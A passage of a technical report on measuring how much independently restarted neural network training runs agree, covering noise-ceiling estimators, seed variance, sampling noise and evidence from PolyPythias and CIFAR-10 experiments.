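*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* multiplies all the random starting weights by a common factor, from 0.1 to 2.5, and compares the accuracies of the finished networks, averaged over ten seeds for each factor. This report treats that factor as part of the recipe, so the paper, despite its title, does not test whether restarts converge.

A nine-layer image network trained with plain gradient descent, at a low learning rate and in batches of 128, reached 85.0% test accuracy from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest. Yet it fitted more than 99.5% of the training images in both cases. The gap was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and it disappeared under a well-tuned standard recipe.

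According to the paper, forgetting depends on the accumulated strength of certain side effects of training. For plain gradient descent, this strength is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore speeds up forgetting a hundredfold, while training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 increases the accumulated strength only about 17-fold. This fits the results for batches of 16, where the higher learning rate cut the gap from 22.8 to 9.7 points and the longer training barely changed it. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, also speeds up forgetting.

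Restarts can still differ despite this. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, Adam and weight decay made networks less stable, so perturbed copies ended up further apart. A network's behaviour can stop depending on how large its starting weights were and still depend on their exact values. Averaging accuracy over ten seeds would also hide disagreement like that found by Summers and Dinneen, where networks with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers on one image in ten.

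Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for traces of the seed itself. They gave untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token the model rated highest. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token would come first about 0.002% of the time if all were equally likely. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first for 6.35% of the sequences. With a second seed, a different token came first for 10.20%. The layers of an untrained transformer push all inputs towards a common direction, which depends on the random weights, and the model gives the highest ratings to tokens that happen to lie in that direction.

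They then trained a model on one pass through a large collection of web text and compared its final hidden layer with that of its own untrained version. The correlation was small and its distribution overlapped with that for a model trained from another seed, but it was consistently higher. This was enough for a method that distinguishes models differing only in their starting weights. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, report that generated text can also reveal which model produced it, even when the models were trained on exactly the same data and differ only in the seed. A trace detectable by pooling thousands of outputs may still be negligible in any single one, so these results are consistent with either a high or a low ceiling.

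### What all restarts of a recipe have in common

Restarts can also agree because of their recipe, as with the goblins, and that recipe includes the architecture. Trained language models tend to attend heavily to the first token of a text, even if it means nothing, which researchers call an attention sink. Li, Tong and colleagues trace this to an imbalance that exists before the model has seen any text. In an untrained transformer, the attention mechanism roughly averages over all the tokens so far, so the variance of its output at position i is about 1/i of the variance for a single token. The first token has nothing to average with, so its output has the highest variance. If they are right, restarts would probably share the attention sink on almost any training text, and someone who saw only the restarts might look for its cause in the data.

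One remedy is to retrain on the same data with other architectures. Suppose restarts of one architecture correlate at 0.85, while networks of different architectures correlate at 0.70. If all the networks vary by the same total amount, the seed accounts for 15% of the variance and the architecture for another 15%. An explanation that also has to hold for a new architecture can then account for at most 70% of the variance. That 70% still includes the effects of anything else the networks share, such as the optimiser. A more capable architecture will also get more answers right, which lowers the agreement but doesn't show much about how the two networks treat the data, so it helps to compare them at equal accuracy.

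Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), compared the order in which copies of a network learn to classify examples. They trained 27 copies of a 50-layer network on ImageNet and, at many points during training, recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Nearly all the copies got an image right or nearly all got it wrong, whereas if they had learned independently, most images would have been classified correctly by a middling share of the copies. As training went on, images moved from the group that nearly all the copies got wrong to the group that nearly all got right. Averaging an image's share over training gives a score for how early networks learn it.

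These scores correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 copies. But averaging over 13 networks removes most of the chance variation, and the formula for averages implies a correlation of only about 0.88 between single networks. Scores from the 50-layer network correlated at 0.97 with those from DenseNet, another modern architecture, and at 0.87 with those from AlexNet, an older network that makes almost twice as many errors. The stronger network first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Hacohen and colleagues also split a training set at random and trained networks on the separate parts. These networks learned a common set of test images in almost the same order, so the order depends on the kind of images in the training set, not on the particular images.

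The shared order disappeared on some artificial data. When the networks sorted striped patches by angle and colour, or told apart points from two overlapping clouds, different restarts learned the examples in different orders. The same happened with real photographs of small mammals whose labels had been shuffled, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. The order depends on the learning method as well as the data. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple rules, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with that of neural networks.

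These results make it hard to say how much of the agreement is due to the data and how much to the network, because changing either one can destroy it. A comparison across architectures shows how much of the agreement remains when the network changes, but it cannot isolate a part that the data would produce under every learning method.

### Agreement between unrelated models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even when they share neither data nor architecture. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input. They compare two networks by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Using Wikipedia pictures and their captions,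 they also found that better language models had more nearest neighbours in common with vision models. They suggest that networks converge because all these data reflect the same world and because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.

If they are right, restarts may agree partly because of regularities that any large collection of text would contain. The agreement would still come from the data, but removing one document or website would change little.

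The models in such surveys differ in many ways at once, so the surveys cannot show what makes them alike. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on datasets with a controlled amount of overlap. In nearly all their tests, networks that shared more data had more similar representations. They also trained two networks on the same images with different labels, such as shape for one and digit for the other, and found that greater overlap between the tasks increased the similarity.

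Several papers from 2026 dispute how far the convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that wide and deep networks get higher similarity scores by chance. After correcting for this, the paper finds that networks still agree about which inputs are close neighbours, but most of the evidence for a common overall layout disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that relations between inputs do converge across the whole layout, while exact distances converge much less. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the conflict to the measures used. Two networks can agree on every input's neighbours but disagree about distances, so measuring one gives little evidence about the other. They also show that the correction for chance can remove a real trend when researchers report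 only the best-matching pair of layers. They consider convergence of the overall layout an open question.

The dispute is mainly a reason to compare restarted networks by their behaviour, not just by their representations. Two networks may represent the same photographs as similar and still put the boundary between cats and dogs in different places.

### Restarting only the fine-tuning

Pretraining a large model many times costs more than most researchers can afford, so they often restart only the fine-tuning. They fine-tune one pretrained model several times, each time putting the examples in a new order and, if the task needs a new final layer, giving that layer new random weights. All the resulting models inherit whatever the pretrained model learned by chance. If it happened to learn an error that other pretraining runs would have avoided, every fine-tuned copy may share that error, and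 their agreement will look like an effect of the data. The shared base model in Duan's experiments could have misled someone similarly.

Fine-tuned copies usually stay closer together than networks trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable under perturbation than randomly initialised ones. Stability depends on the task, however, and more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable, with the largest barriers. They suspect that the model had fitted its pretraining text too closely, which made it brittle. They saw a similar loss of stability when fine-tuning OLMo, an open language model, on school mathematics problems.

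Fine-tuning restarts are the right design for a developer who has already chosen a base model and wants to know whether repeating the fine-tuning would give the same result. They cannot show what the pretraining text would produce in a new model. That requires several pretraining restarts, each fine-tuned several times. The correlation between models with different bases then gives the ceiling for the whole process, and the extra correlation between models with the same base shows how much of their agreement comes from chance in pretraining.

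## Estimating the ceiling from a few runs

A researcher can estimate the seed variance and the variance of the mean run, and from them the ceiling, with only a few restarts.

1. Choose the behaviour measure and the inputs, and give every restart the same inputs.
2. Train k restarts with the same data and recipe, varying every source of chance that the ceiling should cover.
3. Remove evaluation noise. Either use a measure that has none, such as a log-probability, or repeat the measurement on each network and subtract the noise that remains.
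4. For each input, compute the variance of the k values, dividing by k − 1. The average of these variances over the inputs estimates the seed variance.
5. For each input, average the k values. Compute the variance of these averages across the inputs, dividing by one less than the number of inputs, and subtract the seed variance divided by k. This estimates the variance of the mean run.
6. Divide the result of step 5 by the sum of the results of steps 4 and 5. This is the estimated ceiling.
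7. Attach an interval that reflects how few runs there are.

Suppose three restarts give these values on four inputs:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The seed variance is 1, and the variance of the four means is 15. Averaging three runs still leaves a third of the seed variance in each mean. Subtracting this 1/3 from 15 leaves 14.67, so the ceiling is 14.67/(14.67 + 1), or 0.936.

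Without the subtraction, the answer would be 15/16, or 0.938. The difference is tiny here because the inputs vary so much more than the runs do, but it is larger when restarts disagree. If three restarts had nothing in common, the means for each input would still have a variance equal to a third of the seed variance, and the uncorrected ratio would be about 0.25 when the true ceiling is zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses random numbers to show that a similar uncorrected share stayed above zero by chance alone in a design with three seeds. The corrected estimate can fall below zero, in which case researchers usually report zero.

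Statistics software gives the same result through an analysis of variance. The F statistic is k times the variance of the means, divided by the variance within inputs, and the ceiling is (F − 1)/(F + k − 1). In the example F is 45, so the ceiling is 44/47, or 0.936 as before. Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation.

Restarts can easily be tested on different inputs by accident, because one seed often controls more than training. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), the seed also determined which problems to hold out for testing. Two of the three seeds produced the same test set, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. The third produced a different test set and a score 11 points away. Most of the spread therefore came from the choice of test problems.

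### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists estimate a noise ceiling by showing a person the same picture several times and measuring how much of the recording repeats. Maier and colleagues analysed the common ways of doing this, derived formulas for four estimators, and checked them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known. They also compared the results with real data, including brain scans of one person who saw 100 images twelve times and of 16 people who watched the first episode of *Sherlock*.

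One popular method splits the repeats at random into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two averages. These averages are noisier than the average of all the repeats, so the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the correlation from r to 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.80, the share of explainable variance in the full average is 0.89, and the highest correlation a model can reach with that average is the square root, 0.94. Another method subtracts the noise from the variance of the averages, as in step 5.

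Both methods estimate the ceiling for predicting the average of all the repeats. In the worked example, it is 14.67/15, or 0.978, compared with 0.936 for a single run. If the ceiling for the average of k runs is R, the ceiling for a single run is R/(k − (k − 1)R).

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling for a single run directly, by correlating each run with the average of the others. This estimate is too low because that average is noisy. Including the run in the average usually makes the estimate too high. In the worked example, the average correlation is 0.942 with the run left out and 0.975 with it included, while the estimated ceiling for a correlation is √0.936, or about 0.968.

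Maier and colleagues treat each recording as a mixture of underlying signals, plus noise. If one person sees a picture repeatedly under identical conditions, the mixture should be the same every time. If different people see the picture, the mixture varies between them because brains differ in anatomy and organisation.

| Estimator | Estimates the ceiling for | Same mixture in every repeat | Different mixtures |
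|---|---|---|---|
| Split halves with Spearman–Brown | The average | Accurate for an even number of equally noisy repeats | Too low, but improves with more repeats |
| Subtracting the noise variance | The average | Accurate | Too low, but improves with more repeats |
| Average of the other repeats | One repeat | Too low, but improves with more repeats | Too low, even with many repeats |
| Average including the repeat | One repeat | Usually too high, but improves with more repeats | Unreliable, and too low with many repeats |

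In simulations with different mixtures, the average that includes the repeat fell below the true ceiling from about eight repeats onwards, so it was no longer an upper bound. A fifth method trains a regression to predict one person's recording from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. In principle it can handle different mixtures, but in practice the regression makes its own errors, and the usual extrapolation assumes that scores level off sooner than they do. Maier and colleagues suspect that this is why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.

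For averaged recordings, they recommend subtracting the noise variance. For single recordings with the same mixture, they treat the two correlations as a lower and an upper bound, provided the recording is not much less noisy than the rest. When the mixtures differ, only lower bounds are available. They then advise reporting a model's result as a range, from its raw score to its score divided by the lower bound, with a maximum of 1.

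The simpler case applies to restarts, even though Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, treated ten networks trained from different seeds as the equivalent of individual subjects. Different mixtures cause trouble in neuroscience because researchers fit a separate prediction to each person, so a personal quirk counts as something a model could predict. Maier and colleagues note that methods with one shared prediction avoid this bias. Nobody fits a data-only explanation to each restart separately, so the bias doesn't arise here.

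Two of the estimators' assumptions can still fail for networks. The first is that noise is independent between repeats. All the estimators count shared noise as signal, and restarts that share a data order or a pretrained base model may also share noise. The second is that each fluctuation in a recording's noise fades quickly, so a longer recording averages the noise out. For a network, this means that chance deviations on different inputs are mostly unrelated. That is untrue of a network that relies on ears instead of fur, because this affects its output on many inputs.

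They recommend subtracting each recording's own average before computing the noise. For networks, this suits a correlation score, but with squared error, any shift that affects a whole run should be kept. They also found that setting negative estimates to zero makes weak signals look stronger than they are. Someone who wants one ceiling for fifty topics should therefore pool the variances before computing it, rather than average fifty ceilings with the negative ones set to zero.

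### Sampling noise and small test sets

Suppose several restarts are each asked a hundred times whether the seahorse emoji exists, and each would say yes about 70% of the time in the long run. Sampling alone gives their percentages a variance of about 21. If the observed variance between restarts is 36, only about 15 of it reflects differences between the networks. In general,

observed variance between restarts = σ² + τ²/m

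where σ² is the seed variance, τ² is the variance of a single reply and m is the number of replies per restart. Subtracting τ²/m gives the seed variance for step 4. In step 5, however, one should subtract the full observed variance divided by k, because the averages contain both kinds of noise.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, removes the sampling noise but also changes what is measured. A restart that gives "yes" a probability of 51% would then look identical to one that gives it 99%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that averaging over many samples leaves the expected score unchanged, while lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote changes it.

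Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. An explanation should predict differences between questions, so those differences belong in the numerator of the ceiling. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only when researchers want to generalise to questions they did not test.

Sampling noise can be much smaller than the differences between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test for three training seeds, while new samples from one finished model typically moved the score by only 0.006. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored ten sets of images from each network. Changing the training seed affected the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images. In both cases, error bars from repeated sampling would make the results look far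 more reproducible than they are.

But in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of a language model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on an 83-problem mathematics test, while resampling a fixed model's answers gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points. Sampling could account for all the apparent variation between the runs.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured each kind of variation separately. The experiment trained small networks with 30 seeds to find a red ball in a grid world, then had each network play 64 maps three more times. For the networks without memory, the variance in success was 0.0911 between maps, 0.0216 between training seeds and 0.1313 between plays by the same network on the same map. The ceiling for predicting a network's chance of success on each map is therefore 0.0911/(0.0911 + 0.0216),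 or 0.81. If the variation between plays counts as noise too, the ceiling falls to 0.37. That lower figure is correct for predicting the result of a single play, but it would greatly understate how much the networks have in common. (These agents learned from their own play, so their seeds also affected the experience they trained on.)

The share of variance between networks that came from evaluation noise also depended heavily on the measure. It was 37% for the overall success rates of memoryless networks, 16% for those of networks with memory, and 76% for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network with memory had learned the task. Replaying the saved networks changed that verdict for 8 of the 30.

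Zhuang and colleagues found that training can vary even when the seed is fixed. *GSLM2* (2026) trains one stage of a speech model eight times with the same seed and subtracts the variance among those runs, which for this model was less than a tenth of the variance between seeds. A researcher measuring the effect of the seed alone should subtract this variance, but a researcher estimating the ceiling should include it.

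A small test set adds another kind of noise when behaviour is measured by overall accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 percentage points better than the rest on the other half, so their lead on the first half came mostly from luck with particular images.

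To estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images, one starts with the variance of the test accuracy and subtracts

(1/n²) × the sum over images of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where n is the number of images and pᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This is the variance that would arise if each network's errors were independent coin flips. Multiplying what is left by n/(n − 1) makes the estimate unbiased. The correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.149 to 0.033 percentage points. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), which used 10,000 runs per setting, the corrected variance was also at least five times smaller than the raw one.

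The correction does not remove real differences in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. The correction reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.80 to 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one.

None of this applies when the measure of behaviour is the network's answer to each input. If two networks classify a photograph differently, their behaviour on it really differs, even if they would be equally accurate on new photographs.

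### How uncertain a few runs leave the ceiling

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. If chance raises or lowers all of a run's outputs together, five restarts provide only five values of this shift, however many inputs the researcher tests. If the shifts are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. The table applies this interval to an estimated ceiling of 0.80, treating the variance of the mean run as known.

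| Restarts | Interval for the seed variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 | 0.09 to 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.72 to 0.85 |

At the other extreme, a run's deviations on different inputs may be independent. Every input then adds information about the seed variance, and a few runs on thousands of inputs can be enough to estimate it. In the worked example, with its four inputs, the standard interval based on F would run from 0.71 to 0.995.

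Real networks probably lie somewhere in between. If a run's deviations on any two inputs have correlation r, then m inputs give about as much information about the seed variance as m/(1 + (m − 1)r²) independent inputs, a number that never exceeds 1/r². With r = 0.5, for example, even a million inputs are equivalent to only about four independent ones, and five restarts leave an interval of roughly 0.55 to 2.3 times the estimated variance.

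Published intervals for the spread between runs can be very wide. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared how much a speech model's unfairness across ethnic groups varied among six training seeds and among five compression levels. The standard deviation among seeds was 2.82 times that among compression levels, but the interval for this ratio ran from 1.2 to 11.4.

Estimating an average takes fewer runs than estimating a variance. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of robot-control tasks for reinforcement learning, the interval around the average score narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds helped little on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to compare two average scores but far too few to estimate a ceiling.

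A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing runs, with repetition. To estimate a ceiling, it should draw whole runs, because all the values from one run depend on the same random seed. With very few runs, it has little to draw from. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) bootstrapped four runs and warns that the intervals describe only the variation among those runs and should not be read as a conventional significance test. A sample also often contains the same run more than once, and the copies are identical. With four runs, this makes the estimated seed variance a quarter too small on average, so the estimated ceiling is too high.

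If you only need an interval around an average score, you can add the variances from the two kinds of uncertainty. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), which tests detectors of faked video, adds the variance from resampling the people in the test to s²/3, where s² is the variance between three training seeds. It then uses a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96.

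### Spending a fixed budget

Training a network usually takes far more compute than testing it, so it makes sense to test every restart on many inputs. Once adding inputs barely improves the estimate of the seed variance, the only way to improve it further is to train more networks.

Repeated evaluation helps only when evaluation noise is a large part of the total noise. Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many pairs of runs are needed to detect a 10-point difference between two kinds of network. Evaluating each network three times reduced this number only from 11 to 9 for the final success rate, but from 93 to 46 for the noisy yes-or-no verdict. Conclusions about new maps still required more maps. A short pilot with repeated evaluations can show whether the main experiment needs more evaluations, runs or maps.

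Large numbers of models can be misleading if they share seeds. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), five models ran on each seed. The seed here set the topic and the false information the models received. Results with the same seed correlated at 0.69, so 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. The paper concludes that the experiment should have used more seeds instead of more models.

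Restarts of fine-tuning have the same weakness. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned seven pretrained models 14 times each and attributed 89.9% of the variance in the results to the pretraining seed. By the same arithmetic, those 98 models estimate an average result less precisely than eight independent ones would. In a replication with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, the share was 73.6%. Either way, if the ceiling is meant to include variation between pretraining seeds, most of the experiment's budget should go to pretraining.

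Someone who already has several recipes to test can save money by pooling their repeat runs to estimate the seed variance. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 recipes, each a different combination of settings, running one recipe five times and the others twice. Each pair of runs gives only one degree of freedom for estimating the variance in loss, but all the runs together give 19, as many as 20 runs of a single recipe. The estimated standard deviation was 0.0036, while an earlier method using one run per recipe had given 0.0102. Pooling assumes that the seed variance is about the same for every recipe, and two runs per recipe are too few to check this well.

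Using public collections of restarts also saves money. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, estimated the seed variance of individual test questions from eight PolyPythias runs. They pooled the variance over ten checkpoints, assuming that it stays about the same throughout training. This nominally gives 70 degrees of freedom, but the effective number is probably lower because a run that is unusual at one checkpoint may still be unusual at the next. They also excluded 36.4% of the questions, mostly by requiring the probability of a correct answer to lie between 10% and 90%. That may suit their aim of finding noisy questions, but a ceiling computed from the remaining questions would apply only to those of medium difficulty. The models have 410 million weights, and Haupt and colleagues say they cannot tell whether larger models would be more or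 less sensitive to the seed.

Guides to choosing the number of seeds usually cover how to show that one recipe scores better than another, not how to estimate a ceiling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, it takes 16 seeds per recipe to confirm a 5-point gain and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain. It also warns against using the wrong spread in this calculation, such as the variation between checkpoints of a single run.

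### Whether to drop failed runs

With few runs, a decision about one of them can determine the result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and ran one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had built five more training sets to try to raise the score before they discovered that every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between two seeds.

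The calculation includes the poor run. Without it, the standard deviation would have been 0.14 points and the variance nearly a thousand times smaller. In 41% of its answers, that run left out the final line that the prompt requested, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. These omissions belong in the calculation, even if they look like formatting mistakes, because the same recipe produced them and nobody could have predicted from the data alone which seed would fail. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the failure would hardly have affected a ceiling for that behaviour.

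A run that stops for reasons unrelated to training, however, can be repeated with the same seed. Reveron-Fonseca lost one run to a planned restart of the computer and another when memory ran low, and repeated both with their original seeds. On that machine, repeating a seed gave exactly the same weights, so the repeats added no randomness. Choosing a new seed could introduce a bias if, for instance, the runs that use too much memory also behave unusually.

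Developers discard some failed runs, and they may want a ceiling for only the networks they would keep. They can compute one if they set the rule for discarding runs in advance and base it on something other than the behaviour they are measuring, such as the training loss. This ceiling applies only to runs that pass the check, and they should report how many failed. If one of three runs fails, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

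## How far restarts agree in practice

Restarts of a language model usually get similar test scores but answer many individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence, from fifty training runs. It took five sizes of Pythia, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and added nine training runs to the original for each, making ten restarts per size. The text and settings stayed the same, while the seed changed the starting weights and the batches. Because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into passages, the seed also changed where the passages began and ended.

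Runs of the same size generally scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests such as ARC Easy and SciQ, which ask science questions. (On four of the eight tests, no size did better than guessing.) To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and C is the share on which they would match if each answered at random with its usual frequencies. Between the original run and its restarts, kappa reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally common answers, C is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two restarts give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The highest possible accuracy in predicting a restart's answers would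 then lie between 62.5% and 79%.

Agreement between restarts was highest when the models had learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that at step 1,000 all the models were choosing the same wrong answers by default. At that point, a model's answers matched those of other restarts better than they matched its own answers at the end of training, where kappa was about 0.5.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights failed. Their loss jumped during training, and they were the only runs of any size to finish more than two standard deviations from the average on a test. This check can miss moderately unusual runs, because with only ten runs an outlier inflates the standard deviation. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. In both runs, statistics of the weights departed from the usual pattern long before scores fell, but they couldn't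 reliably predict a run's final score until at least 120,000 steps into training, which is too late to save much computing.

Measures of gender bias also varied widely between restarts. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly written tests, not to real differences between the models.

### Growing apart while improving

Multiple-choice answers show only which option a model ranks highest. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each model size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The average KL divergence between two runs went through four phases during training.

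| Training steps | Distance between restarts | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Learning to continue patterns from earlier in the text |

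The smallest models hardly came together again in the last phase, and finished about as far apart as they had started. One of the five seeds is among the two that failed at 410 million weights, so the average for that size may overstate how far apart its ordinary runs are. The phases were similar on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Restarts of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also moved apart and then slowly came together, although the saved models begin too late in training to show the first two phases.

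The loss fell throughout training, even while the restarts' predictions were moving apart. This can happen because the restarts all start with nearly the same error. Suppose "pepper" really follows "salt and" 70% of the time. At first, every restart gives "pepper" its overall frequency whatever the context, which is close to zero, so they all agree and are all about 70 points too low. Later, three restarts give it 60%, 70% and 80%, which are much closer to the truth but further from one another. As before, the average squared error is σ² plus the square of the restarts' shared error. Training can reduce this total while σ² grows, as long as the squared shared error falls by more. But σ² can never exceed the average squared error, so restarts that came close enough to the truth would have to agree. Restarts of the smallest models may stay apart because they never get that close.

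The data can explain more of the behaviour even after the restarts' predictions have diverged. While the models ignore context, "pepper" has the same probability after every passage, so there is no variation between passages to explain. Suppose that later in training, half the test passages are like "salt and", where the restarts give "pepper" the three probabilities above. The other half are like "she parked the", where every restart gives "pepper" a probability of almost zero. Var(μ) is then 1,225 and the average seed variance is about 33, so the ceiling is 0.97.

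Fehlauer and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of words. Restarts agreed well where the next token was common or a function word such as "the" or "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had been before training. The divergence was about 0.06 where the next token was "'t", as in "don't", and 2.87 where it was the word fragment "LEY". Because function words are also common, the researchers fitted a regression with both properties, and frequency still mattered. Restarts agreed strongly on tokens that the finished model predicted very easily, but above about one bit of surprise, agreement changed little as tokens became harder to predict.

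These differences matter when studying a strange answer. Restarts that agree on grammar may still disagree on an obscure name or fact, and their average agreement over ordinary text would hide this because so much of that text is common words.

### Why image classifiers' scores vary

Keller Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Apart from luck with particular images, they were almost equally accurate. They averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

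Some images are harder than others, but a network's mistake on one image barely helps predict whether it will classify another correctly. For instance, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network's score therefore behaves like the result of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. Such coin flips would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149.

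Jordan derives a formula for how much this luck affects scores on two-class tasks. If networks have an average error rate of e, the variance of their scores on n test images is about e/2n. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into 511 two-class tasks by grouping its ten classes in different ways, and the formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation between tasks in the spread of scores.

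Differences in test scores between restarts come almost entirely from the luck of which examples are in the test set, but only if the networks have trained for long enough. After 64 passes through the data, almost all the variation was luck of this kind. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and 0.52 points would have remained even on an unlimited test set, so some networks really were better than others.

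Agreement between restarts also depends on the training recipe, and can differ greatly even between recipes that produce equally accurate networks. Jordan reduced accuracy to 87.5% in two ways, by removing 80% of the training images and by removing the random flips and shifts. The scores varied 3.5 times as much without the flips and shifts as with fewer images.

A few restarts may be enough to estimate a ceiling here, because errors on different images are nearly independent. But Jordan measured this independence in whether answers were right or wrong, on images like those in the training set. It did not hold on images of a different kind.

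Jordan's earlier version of the paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), also examined where the variation comes from, using separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the images and the augmentation. After one pass through the data, changing one of the three produced 25–40% less variation in accuracy than changing all of them. After 64 passes, changing the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for changing all three. After 128 passes, networks that differed only because a single weight had been multiplied by 1.001 disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Differences in training length may therefore explain some of the conflict between studies of the separate sources.

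*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Five runs in each condition were too few to detect a moderate difference between these figures.

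### Agreement between accurate networks

Two accurate networks will agree on most inputs simply because both are right. If each classifies 90% of images correctly, they must agree on at least 80%, since their errors can cover at most 20%. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) calculate this lower bound for any number of networks by subtracting the sum of their error rates from one.

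The CIFAR-10 networks in Summers and Dinneen's experiments were about 90% accurate and agreed on 89.3% of images. It is more useful to compare this figure with the agreement expected from two equally accurate networks whose errors are independent. Both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both wrong on 1%. With ten classes, they might occasionally choose the same wrong one, which brings their expected agreement to about 81.1%. The measured agreement is only 8 points higher, giving a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

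The kappa in PolyPythias does not remove this effect. It corrects for how often each model picks A, B, C or D, but still counts as agreement every question that both models answered correctly.

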